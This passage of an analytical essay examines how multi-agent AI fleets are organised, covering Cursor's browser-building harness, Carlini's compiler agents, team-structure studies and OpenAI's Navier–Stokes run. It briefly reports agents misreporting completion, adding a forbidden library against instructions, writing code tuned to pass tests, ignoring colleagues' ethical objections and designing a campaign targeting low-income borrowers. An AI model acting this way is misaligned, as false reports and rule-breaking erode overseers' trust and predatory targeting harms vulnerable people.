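Lin then replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control. Any agent can read the file at any time, but an agent's change fails if the file has changed since that agent last read it. If two agents try to claim the same free task, the first succeeds and the second has to read the file again. With no lock, an agent can't hold up the others by failing to release it.

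This reduced the waiting, but the agents still made small, safe changes and avoided the difficult parts of the browser, so the code kept changing for long periods without much progress. Lin attributes this to the lack of an agent responsible for the whole project. Large changes are more likely than small ones to conflict with other agents' work, and no agent in a fleet of equals was assigned to make them. This explanation is plausible, but Cursor did not publish a test of it using equal amounts of computation, like the one Kim and colleagues ran on different team structures.

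### Planners, workers and a judge

Lin then separated the roles. In the January description, planners explore the code and create tasks, and they can create sub-planners for particular areas. Workers take one task each, finish it and submit the result without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether the fleet should continue, and the next cycle starts fresh.

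The February account breaks this into three designs. In the first, one planner wrote the whole plan in advance, an executor agent carried it out by handing tasks to workers, and the judge decided whether to run another cycle. The fleet made progress on hard problems, but each cycle took as long as its slowest worker, and nobody could correct a bad plan until the next cycle. So Lin merged the planner into the executor, which could revise its plan at any time, and dropped the judge because the agents were fairly good at following instructions through to the end. The executor then started sleeping at random, stopped launching agents, wrote code itself and claimed the job was done. Lin concluded that it had too many jobs at once.

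In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the user's whole request and writes no code. When part of the job is big enough to split off, the planner creates a sub-planner for it, which can create sub-planners of its own. Each worker has its own copy of the code and no information about the rest of the fleet. When a worker finishes, it writes a handoff covering what it did, any concerns and any departures from the task, and the harness delivers this to the planner that requested the work. If the handoff reports a problem, the planner can create more tasks, even if it had already judged its work complete.

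Lin had also added an integrator, an agent that checked and merged the other agents' work. The single integrator became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers, much like the lock, and Lin removed it.

### A week of commits

The agents worked on the browser for close to a week and wrote over 1 million lines of code in 1,000 files. The January post describes hundreds of concurrent agents. Lin told the programmer Simon Willison that the number peaked at about 2,000, with about 300 on each of several large machines (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). Lin's team, rather than the agents, made the top-level split, dividing the browser into separate streams of work, each with its own harness and machine. At the time of the interview, the fleet working on CSS, the language that controls how pages look, had been running for almost 46 hours. It had a root planner and eight other planners, and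 had finished 232 tasks, with 111 more in progress.

The system peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour. FastRender had nearly 30,000 commits by the time of the interview, so the average was below 180 an hour even if they all came from that one week.

Lin got this speed partly by allowing errors. When every commit had to be perfect, one small mistake could halt the fleet, because many agents would abandon their tasks to fix it and then overwrite each other's repairs. Under the looser rule, agents could submit code that didn't compile into a working program and leave others to repair it. Lin says the error rate stayed small and constant, though a project run this way needs a clean-up pass before release.

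In a second experiment, closer to ordinary software work, agents moved Cursor's own code from Solid to React, two toolkits for building user interfaces. Over more than three weeks, they added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. The result was passing Cursor's automated tests in January but still needed careful human review.

### Did the browser work?

According to Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X that the browser "kind of works", and the post drew over 6 million views. Two days after the January account, a pseudonymous programmer tried to build the browser, but the build failed with 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) reported that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. Cursor had not pointed to any version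 that worked.

Lin, posting as wilsonzlin on the forum Hacker News, replied that the published code was a "live incubator for the harness". It could be incomplete at any given moment but did converge, Lin wrote, and a newer snapshot fixed the build. The policy of tolerating errors makes this believable, but it doesn't excuse publishing a browser without the clean-up pass, which left outsiders no way to check the claim.

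Once the build was fixed, the browser ran. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) describes opening Google's home page and finding it mostly correct, except for unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. In the later demonstration, Wikipedia and CNN were usable but slow. The agents had disabled JavaScript, the language behind most interactive pages, while they were still building the engine for it.

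Truell had also said that the rendering engine was "from-scratch", with its own JavaScript machinery. Another Hacker News user, nindalf, pointed out that FastRender relied on libraries for reading HTML and CSS from Servo, an existing open-source browser, and on QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine. Lin agreed that the agents should have written some of these parts themselves, but denied that they had only wired libraries together, because they were developing much of the page layout, drawing and text handling within the project. The project's own JavaScript engine was also under development, starting from a copy of Lin's earlier parser.

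The agents had chosen almost all of the libraries. Lin had told them to build from scratch but had not specified which libraries that ruled out. One agent apparently added QuickJS rather than wait for other agents to finish the JavaScript engine. In a later run, Lin listed the forbidden libraries, which corrected the problem.

The hardest criticism to answer is about design. A self-described browser expert, polyglotfacto, told wilsonzlin that the code was more than a collection of libraries, but that its rendering loop did not follow web standards and could never support a real browser engine. Lin conceded a similar problem with the first version, which was built without JavaScript and had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser. Lin blamed the original specification. By July, Lin judged that the whole browser "fell far short of polished software".

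*One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how embedding-shapes later built a simpler browser by directing a single agent for three days. The browser has 20,000 lines, uses no third-party libraries in Rust, the programming language of both projects, and successfully displays HTML and CSS. A person steered that agent, so the comparison isn't a clean test of fleet size, but it does suggest that most of FastRender's million lines were unnecessary for displaying a simple page. Extra agents often add little in coding. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), extra agents raised scores by about 1 to 5 percentage points at up to 3.8 times the cost.

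### What people changed and what planners controlled

Lin and colleagues, not the agents, made every change to the fleet's structure. To decide what to change, they logged every message and command and used Cursor's own AI to search the logs for patterns. The equal agents did not appoint a leader when their work stalled, and the overloaded executor did not hand its planning to another agent. Because the agents had no authority to make such changes, we can't tell from the experiments whether they could have designed a better structure.

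In the final design, planners could create sub-planners without asking anyone, and the tasks they generated determined how much work the workers had. Once a run had started, people could stop it but not steer it. The wording of the prompt still affected the planners' staffing decisions. When told to generate "many tasks", planners created few, but when asked for 20 to 100, they made much more ambitious plans.

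Lin's July account, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, gives the best evidence that the human redesign mattered. It compares the old and new harnesses on the same job, rebuilding the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, with the same models and time budget. With the model Grok 4.5, the old fleet made 68,000 commits in two hours and ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts, where agents had made incompatible changes to the same code, and Cursor paused it. The new fleet had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and passed 80 percent of a hidden test suite.

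Cursor changed many things between the two versions, so the result doesn't show which change helped most. In the new harness, a neutral agent resolves merge conflicts. Workers can flag a file that has grown too large, which blocks further changes until another agent has split it up. In the old fleet, two planners could unknowingly build the same thing, so Cursor now prompts planners to make design decisions themselves and to ensure that no two tasks they delegate involve deciding the same question. Planners who knew about each other could also keep reversing each other's changes to the same files, so agents now record their decisions in shared design documents.

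The new fleet can also set some of its own rules. Its agents write a shared "Field Guide", and the harness inserts the guide's index into every new agent's context. People limit only the guide's length, so an agent can add a working rule to it without anyone's approval.

Cursor's commercial versions have alternated between delegating more and delegating less. The long-running agents it offered customers in February propose a plan and wait for approval, according to Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026). In September, Lindh's *Introducing Projects* presented a coordinator that writes no code, directs up to thousands of subagents and takes instructions from its user at any time. On one internal project, the coordinator makes a lasting change to how the system checks later work by adding an automated check whenever it sees the same mistake twice. FastRender's workers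 could not message each other, but Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026) reports that since the renaming, agents in one terminal session can do so while the user watches and intervenes.

### Sixteen agents and no orchestrator

Also in February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 equal agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had written a large compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. There was no orchestrator, so each agent picked its own next task, usually the most obvious one.

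An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file named after the task, such as parse_if_statement.txt, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, which tracked changes to the code, forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished its task, it merged its work with the other agents' changes and removed the file. The harness then started a new session in that agent's place.

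Cursor had put one lock on the file that every agent needed. Carlini's agents each locked a single task, so an agent that forgot to release its lock would block only that task. They also had hundreds of failing tests to choose from, and could use them to see what was left to do and whether they had done it. This may be why Carlini doesn't report the drift into easy work that Cursor saw, although the models and projects also differed.

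| Power | Cursor's final browser fleet | Carlini's compiler fleet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staffing | Planners create sub-planners and the tasks that workers pick up | Carlini sets the number of agents and gives some of them special roles, such as removing duplicate code |
| Communication | Lin fixes the links: workers report only to the planner that requested the task | Carlini fixes the links: agents share code and notes but cannot message each other |
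| Rules | Planners divide the work; Lin defines the roles and how many errors to tolerate | Agents choose their own tasks; Carlini writes the locking procedure and the tests |
| Resources | Planners affect spending through the tasks they create; people provide the machines | Agents affect spending through how long they work on a task; Carlini decides how many run |

The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. It used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens. By comparison, Cursor's CSS fleet had used 12.9 billion input tokens and 514 million output tokens after less than two days, according to its display.

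Parallel work stalled when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Compiling the kernel was a single task, so the agents no longer had a list of separate failures to divide among themselves. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini got the agents making progress again by changing the test. The new version used GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files and the agents' compiler for a random selection of the rest. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in that selection. If it failed, an agent could switch some of those files back to GCC to narrow down the cause. The same 16 agents could now find and fix different bugs without a manager.

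The finished compiler has 100,000 lines and can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, although on one of them it relies on GCC for a small part of the job. It passes 99 percent of most compiler test suites. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) and judged it a competent textbook implementation. But several design choices seemed aimed at passing tests, and he expected the compiler to do poorly on programs outside those tests. Carlini tried hard to fix the remaining faults but only partly succeeded, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that already worked.

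## Experiments on which team structure suits which task

Cursor arrived at planners and workers by trial and error, and its results don't show whether the same arrangement would suit a tax return or a mathematical proof. A manager agent that controls its own fleet would face that question with every new job, and the findings so far conflict. Kim and colleagues found that teams often do worse than a single agent. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) found that agents do best when nobody assigns their roles. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) more than doubled a model's success on hard mathematics by organising its agents in phases.

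### Five structures on the same budget

Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, compared a single agent with independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams on six benchmarks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which came to 260 combinations of structure, benchmark and model after Anthropic retired one model partway through. Every structure had the same prompts and tools and an average of 4,800 tokens per trial. The standard team had three working agents. In an independent team, the harness joined their answers. In a decentralised team, the agents debated for three rounds. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directed them for up to five rounds.

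The table gives the single agent's average success rate, then the relative change when a team did the same work.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance-Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across websites) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
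| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks with 2 tools) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

On the financial questions, the success rate rose from 34.9 to 63.1 percent, a relative gain of 80.8 percent. Decentralised teams beat single agents by 9.2 percent on BrowseComp-Plus and 5.6 percent on Workbench. Averaged over all six benchmarks, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents.

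The logs show that the finance and Minecraft results differed because the finance tasks could be split into separate parts and the Minecraft tasks couldn't. For a question about a merger, one agent can read the news, another the company's official filings, and a third can look at the effect on operations. A single agent has to work through these sources in turn and covers none of them in depth. To craft a diorite wall, an agent looks up the recipe, puts the stone on the grid and crafts the item, and each step depends on the one before. The centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe takes one action and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had useful work to do.

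Messages about needless subtasks still use tokens. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and a centralised team took 27.7. If each had 4,800 tokens in total, the single agent could use about 670 per turn and the team about 170.

The budgets may not have been equal. Single agents and centralised teams succeeded about equally often overall (46.6 and 46.3 percent), yet Kim and colleagues report three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agents. Both can be true only if the teams used about three times as many tokens, perhaps because the matched budget covers reasoning but not messages. If so, the teams did worse on PlanCraft despite using more tokens, and part of their gain on finance may come from the extra computing.

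The budget was also tiny. Each session in Carlini's compiler project produced about 70,000 tokens on average, nearly 15 times as many as a whole trial here. This matters most for what Kim and colleagues conclude about size. They fit the number of turns to the number of agents n:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The formula predicts 157 turns for ten agents, so a budget of 4,800 tokens leaves about 30 per turn, hardly more than a sentence. This budget causes the hard limit of three or four agents that Kim and colleagues describe, but their own tests don't always show that limit. When they varied the team size, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents.

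### Error amplification

In an independent team, no agent compares the answers, so one agent's mistake ends up in the result. An orchestrator reads its subagents' work before combining it and may notice any mistakes. Kim and colleagues measure this difference as "error amplification", which they set at 1 for a single agent. It was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams.

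The factor of 17 estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on an analysis of the tokens in the logs. The difference in failed tasks was much smaller. Independent teams failed 63 percent of tasks and single agents 53.4 percent, a ratio of about 1.2. The token-based measure also had no significant effect of its own on success once the statistical model accounted for other measures of coordination. The ranking of the four structures is more credible than the multiples.

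Single agents overlooked something they had already established at a rate of 15.8 to 25.2 percent, and an orchestrator reduced this to 8.3 percent. Hybrid teams, which add direct links between subagents, misread messages or clashed over tasks at a rate of 12.4 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for centralised teams. A manager agent that adds links between subagents to improve teamwork could easily make it worse.

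### The 45 percent threshold

When a single agent already does well, a team has less to add, but it still has to pay for coordination. Kim and colleagues estimate the point at which the cost overtakes the benefit. In their equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero at P = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17, which they convert to a success rate of about 45 percent. Above that, more agents lower the predicted score.

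The threshold is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true crossing point could be much higher or lower. The 260 combinations also come from only six benchmarks, so they aren't 260 independent pieces of evidence. When Kim and colleagues correct for this, the p-value of the 0.236 term rises from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. They still call this effect their most robust finding, but the term that remains significant after the correction is a different one, and it shows only that teams tend to do better on tasks where single agents do better. The threshold did hold for 15 of the 16 pairings of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

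A later experiment had the opposite result. @IT's *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？* reports that the AI company Cohere had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rebuild 200 programs without seeing their code. The rebuilt programs passed 52.1 percent of the hidden tests on average when one agent worked alone, and 61.8 percent when it led a team. With more detailed instructions on planning, building and checking, the scores were 57.7 and 63.1 percent. The single agent scored above Kim and colleagues' threshold both times, but the team still did better, at four to seven times the cost. The share of tests passed isn't quite the same as a success rate, but the team's higher spending is the most likely explanation for the different result. The threshold applies to a fixed budget, so it doesn't rule out that a team would help someone willing to pay more.

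The better instructions also nearly halved the team's lead, from 9.7 points to 5.4. A manager agent would do well to try rewriting the instructions before adding agents.

### Picking the best structure without predicting the score

Kim and colleagues combined everything they had measured into one equation with 20 parameters. On combinations not used to fit it, the equation had an R² of 0.373, meaning it accounted for a little over a third of the variation in success rates. Yet it correctly predicted the best structure 87 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random choice and 54 percent for a rule based only on the model's ability.

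These two results are compatible because an error that affects every structure equally makes the predicted scores wrong without changing their ranking. If an equation predicts 50 percent for a single agent and 40 percent for a team, and the true figures are 30 and 20, the prediction still leads to the right choice.

There are reasons not to rely on the 87 percent, though. The unseen combinations came from the same six benchmarks, so the equation had data on each kind of task, and its predictions of success rates were poor on a benchmark that Kim and colleagues left out entirely. The measures of coordination also add surprisingly little, since a version with just the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an R² of 0.360.

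Kim and colleagues also tried three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. For each model, the equation recommended a hybrid team and predicted a score of 56 percent. Hybrid teams scored between 39 and 44 percent, and a centralised or decentralised team did better every time. Changing the model on a familiar task caused all three wrong recommendations. A manager agent could use the equation as a first guess, but it would need to run its own tests after every model upgrade.

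### Agents that choose their own roles

Dochkina, at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, ran more than 25,000 tasks with eight models and 4 to 256 agents, mainly to compare four protocols that differ in what an agent knows when it takes on a role. The scores are from a pilot with eight agents running GPT-4.1-mini.

| Protocol | What an agent has to go on | Quality score |
| --- | --- | --- |
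| Coordinator | A role that one agent has assigned to it | 0.640 |
| Sequential | The finished work of every agent before it | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | The roles that the other agents intend to take | 0.510 |
| Shared | The roles that agents took on earlier tasks | 0.503 |

The Sequential protocol beat the Shared one by 44 percent, a gap of 1.86 standard deviations. In a larger test, 16 agents worked on tasks with several phases, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. Sequential beat Coordinator by 12 to 14 percent with each of three models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sequential scored 0.875 and Coordinator scored 0.767.

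In the Sequential protocol, Dochkina fixes only the order in which the agents work. Each agent reads the task and everything its predecessors have written, decides what role to play, and either contributes or stays out. Suppose the first three agents have drawn up the design, the timetable and the budget for the new security system. The fourth might notice that none of them has covered the legal requirements and take the role of compliance auditor. Under the Shared protocol, all the agents choose their roles at once, so three of them might become compliance auditors.

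The roles were mostly temporary. Sixteen agents running Claude took on 115 different roles over ten tasks, and in one set of experiments eight agents came up with 5,006 role names. Claude agents did not take part 8.6 percent of the time. In a test of simple tasks with 256 agents, about 45 percent were idle, and quality was no better than with 64. But the 64-agent team had already scored 0.964 out of 1, which left little room for improvement.

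Dochkina concludes that self-organisation suits only strong models because weaker ones do better with fixed roles, but the evidence for this is thin. In a separate test with eight agents, free choice of roles raised Claude's score by 3.5 percent and lowered that of GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model, by 9.6 percent. But GLM-5 was also one of the three models that did better under Sequential than under Coordinator, and GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, did best under Sequential too. Weaker models may have trouble inventing a role from nothing, but they seem to manage when they can read what the other agents have done.

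### What a language model's marks can show

A language model assigned all the quality scores. In the larger test, GPT-5.4 rated each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. Dochkina divided the total by 16, so 0.875 means 14 points and 0.767 means a little over 12.

The lowest possible score is 0.25, so the percentages depend on where the scale starts. If it started at zero, the same two-point gap would be a lead of 21 percent instead of 14. It makes no sense to compare this lead with the 80.8 percent that Kim and colleagues found on financial questions, which have right answers.

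It's also unclear what the judge's scores measure. Language models may favour longer answers, as Dochkina acknowledges, and under Sequential each agent can see which topics are missing and add them. That could produce a better plan or just one that looks complete. Nobody carried out the plans, and no person graded them. Getting the same result with three models doesn't resolve this, because the same judge scored all three.

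Dochkina did not match the token budgets either. The efficiency figures for the DeepSeek model imply about 28,000 tokens per task under Coordinator, compared with 47,000 under Sequential. The comparison also did not include a single agent, so one agent with 47,000 tokens might have done as well as sixteen.

### Premature convergence on hard mathematics

Lattimer and colleagues tested structures on problems that do have right answers. They start from research on human organisations, which they want to turn into a science of managing agents. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol the 23 hardest problems from ArXivMath, a set of research-level questions. Independent agents solved 8 of them (35 percent), a team of four solved 13 (57 percent), and an organisation that worked in phases solved 18 (78 percent).

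Agents that work together tend to settle on one line of reasoning too early, which Lattimer and colleagues call falling into an idea basin. Suppose four agents are trying to prove an inequality. One suggests induction, and the others read the suggestion and improve it. They end up with four versions of an induction that can't work, and none has tried the geometric argument that would have taken a page. People do this too, but Lattimer and colleagues say agents are especially prone to it because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and because language models tend to agree with what others tell them, even when it is wrong.

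The phased organisation explores alternatives to the first idea and has a team check each promising answer, so it gets some of the variety of independent work and some of the error-checking of a team. It solved only five more problems than the ordinary team of four, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Extra attempts alone can also raise scores on hard problems, so the gain is evidence for phases only to the extent that the phased organisation had no more computing available than the team.

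Teams can also struggle when one agent knows more than the rest. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) reports a study from Emory and Stanford in which teams performed worse than their best member, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The agents moved towards an average of the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams moved further.

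Lattimer and colleagues also ran the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams, in a test called ProgramLab. The better arrangement gained up to 13 points, but which one was better depended on the task. This matches contingency theory in management research, which holds that no single way of organising is best for every job. One group presumably spreads a discovery faster, while separate teams are less likely to all follow the same bad idea.

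### Superstitious learning

A manager agent that reorganised its fleet and watched the results could learn which structures work, but it could also draw false conclusions. Suppose it adds a reviewer just as an easy batch of tickets arrives. The success rate goes up because the tickets are easier, but the agent credits the reviewer, makes it permanent and writes a rule that every future team must have one. Researchers who study human organisations call this superstitious learning, and Lattimer and colleagues report that it applies to agents too.

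Moonshot had a similar problem judging which of Kimi's subagents were worth creating, but Kimi could train on thousands of problems with known answers. The problem is harder for a manager in daily operation, which may reorganise only twice a month while the work keeps changing.

Unlike human staff, agents can be rolled back, copied and given the same work again, as Lattimer and colleagues note. The manager could run Tuesday's tickets twice from the same starting point, with and without the reviewer, and compare the results. This would double the cost of handling the tickets, and the copies would have to work in a simulation so that no customer was refunded twice.

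### Where the findings fit together

Kim and colleagues speak well of central coordination, while Dochkina's agents did best under a protocol without it, but much of this disagreement comes from using "coordination" to mean different things. Dochkina's coordinator assigns roles once, and the other agents then work in parallel with nobody checking the results. Kim and colleagues' orchestrator reviews the agents' work over up to five rounds, and they credit this review with catching errors. Dochkina found that teams whose coordinator never checks the work do worse than teams whose agents read each other's finished work in turn, but better than teams whose agents know only each other's intentions or past roles. Kim and colleagues have no result that contradicts this.

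The Sequential protocol also has no counterpart among Kim and colleagues' four team structures. Each agent reads everything before it and adds a piece, so the team works much like a single agent with a long history that periodically changes roles. The protocol's success fits well with their finding that a single agent benefits from having the whole context in one place.

In all three studies, agents did worst on average when they couldn't see each other's current work and had nobody to plan or check it. Independent teams came last in Kim and colleagues' overall ranking, with 37 percent. Dochkina's Shared protocol also came last, and so did the independent agents on the mathematics problems.

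The nature of the task explains a good deal of the rest. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, report that teams of models follow classical laws of distributed computing, the study of many computers working on one job. The best known of these is Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work can run in parallel, n workers can speed up the whole by at most

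1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Under Amdahl's law, ten agents finish a job 5.3 times as fast as one agent if nine-tenths of the work can run in parallel, and 1.8 times as fast if only half can. The law is about time, whereas Kim and colleagues measured success, but the two are related when the budget is fixed. Almost none of the work in the Minecraft crafting tasks can run in parallel.

Cohere's experiment shows that the best team structure can differ between stages of a single task. On the programs whose code the agents couldn't see, a team that used workers only for research and planning scored 63.6 percent for $249, while one that used them at every stage scored 63.2 percent for $510. On a second benchmark, which spelled out what to build, delegating the building usually worked best, though a single agent had already solved 12 of its 16 tasks. The best team size also depended on the stage. Adding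 researchers kept helping up to 16, because each found out something new about the hidden program, but the score fell slightly with more than four builders. This agrees with the phased mathematics system and suggests that a good manager would change C and Ω several times within one job.

The studies agree less on team size. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents mostly add speed and that their help with harder problems diminishes quickly. Dochkina's flat scores and Cohere's small gains are consistent with this, but neither study tested large fleets on problems that a small fleet fails to solve.

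### What remains unexplained

On Terminal-Bench, a centralised team did 19.2 percent worse than a single agent, even though the single agent solved only 34.4 percent of the tasks, well below the threshold. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark having only two tools, which leaves an orchestrator little to organise. They also argue that having many tools hurts teams, but on Workbench, which has 16, a centralised team did only 1.2 percent worse than a single agent. Some of the drop on Terminal-Bench may be chance, since each combination was tested on only 20 problems.

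Dochkina's results are also in tension with those of Lattimer and colleagues. The Sequential protocol did best in Dochkina's experiments, although every agent but the first reads all the earlier work, which should hurt the team if reading other agents' work early traps it in one idea. A reasonable guess is that the tasks explain the difference. A security plan has many sections, so the other fifteen agents can agree with the first agent's approach and still have plenty to write, whereas a proof may depend on one idea that the first agent missed. Testing this explanation would require running the Sequential protocol on problems with right answers.

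According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to reach goals together. Such a model might waste fewer turns on coordination than the GPT-5 agents that Kim and colleagues tested in teams. Task, budget and model all differ between the three studies, so comparing them can't show how much each factor matters.

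### Whether an AI chose the structure

In all three studies, people chose the team structures. Kim and colleagues assigned each team its links and rules. Dochkina's agents had some power over staffing, since they chose their roles and whether to take part, but they could not switch protocols. Lattimer and colleagues designed the phases of their mathematics system.

*Multi-Agent Coordination Adaptation via Structure-Guided Orchestration* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes MACA, a system that receives a task and a token budget. MACA scores each agent in a fixed pool for relevance, drops those below a cut-off, and estimates which links between the rest are likely to be useful. A policy trained to maximise accuracy minus a penalty for tokens used then decides at each step which agent to call next, or whether to stop. MACA scored 8.42 percent higher on average than other adaptive systems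 while using 43.19 percent fewer tokens. So a program can improve results by choosing the agents and links for each task. But the benchmarks were short exercises in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and MACA can't create an agent outside its pool. It learns about structure only during training, so it doesn't revise its approach if it later performs poorly.

Newer agents have more freedom to organise themselves. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI's agents create their own structures to suit the task. The management scholar Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, gives up his earlier view that people would have to design organisations for agents. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a twelve-week experiment in which research agents from 35 laboratories opened 229 chat rooms and founded their own journal, while people set the agents' budgets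 and topics. The agents were good at checking results but produced few new ideas. None of these accounts includes a control group that used the same models and budget in a structure chosen by people, so they show that agents can organise themselves but not how well they do it.

Such a test would also have to measure more than success at the task. Infobae describes a study by Anthropic and the MATS research programme that compared single agents with teams on 12 simulated business and software tasks. The teams did better on the commercial goal every time, and worse on ethics. When asked how a bank could earn more from new loans, a single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory lending. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team drew up a campaign aimed at people in low-income areas and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics,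 so a manager agent that chose its structure by the business score alone would have picked the team. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider the whole problem, and some ignored messages from colleagues who raised objections. The gap between single agents and teams was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5 than with two older models.

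## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run: ten thousand agents and who directed them

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed under these equations. In September 2026, a fleet of OpenAI's agents proved that it can. They showed that a smooth outside force can set a resting fluid spinning in a vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time, even though its energy stays finite.

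The proof answered one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The group that found it had about 10,000 agents running at once, five times as many as Cursor's browser fleet at its peak and nearly 40 times as many as Dochkina's largest team. Most of what outsiders know about how the agents worked comes from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), a later paper on the same equations, points out that the technical papers describe no method.

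### From a rumour to a proof

OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they decided to try the new model on all the open ones. They added a few other important problems and some easier ones. Sébastien Bubeck led the effort, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*.

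OpenAI's researchers also decided how to divide the agents. The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and proving any one of them counts as a solution. Versions A and B say that the fluid always moves smoothly, while C and D say that the smooth motion can break down. The researchers gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. Nobody knew which could be proved, and the split ensured that some agents would keep looking for a breakdown even if the rest became convinced that there was none.

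Inside a group, the agents had more freedom. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message other members of their group, and they decided for themselves what to send.

The agents first succeeded on one of the easier problems, which concerned the Euler equations. These describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. People had picked the problem, and OpenAI's researchers were surprised that the agents found a proof.

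The researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and put the Euler result in those agents' prompts. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.

They had also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, but this meant that one group couldn't build on another's discoveries. After some time they had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, pull together the most useful insights from each group, and they used the results to write follow-up prompts. Codex selected the insights, but people decided to share ideas between the groups and chose when to do it. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

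The agents finished on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. Since the Euler proof had taken about 50 hours, the concentrated effort on Navier–Stokes can't have lasted much more than 38. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and verifying it. OpenAI again made the decision to have the proof checked this way.

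The run also started a dispute over credit. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been using OpenAI's tools on closely related problems, and that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from their unpublished work. OpenAI says it never saw that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result, in which the fluid reaches infinite speed with nothing pushing it from outside, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*.

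### Who held the four powers

| Power | What people decided | What agents decided | What OpenAI has not disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staffing | How many agents to run, and on which model | Nothing that OpenAI has reported | Whether agents could start or stop other agents |
| Communication | Who belonged to which group, and when ideas passed between groups | What to tell other members of the group | Whether a message went to one agent, a few or the whole group |
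| Rules | Which version each group worked on, and that groups should try different approaches | How to work together within a group | Whether some agents led or checked others |
| Resources | When to move agents from one problem to another | How much effort to put into each idea | Whether each agent had its own limit |

Ethan Mollick writes on One Useful Thing that the problem was apparently solved "using AI alone". That is fair if it means that people supplied no mathematical ideas, as OpenAI's account suggests, but it leaves out the decisions in the second column. According to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), OpenAI's paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced the result together.

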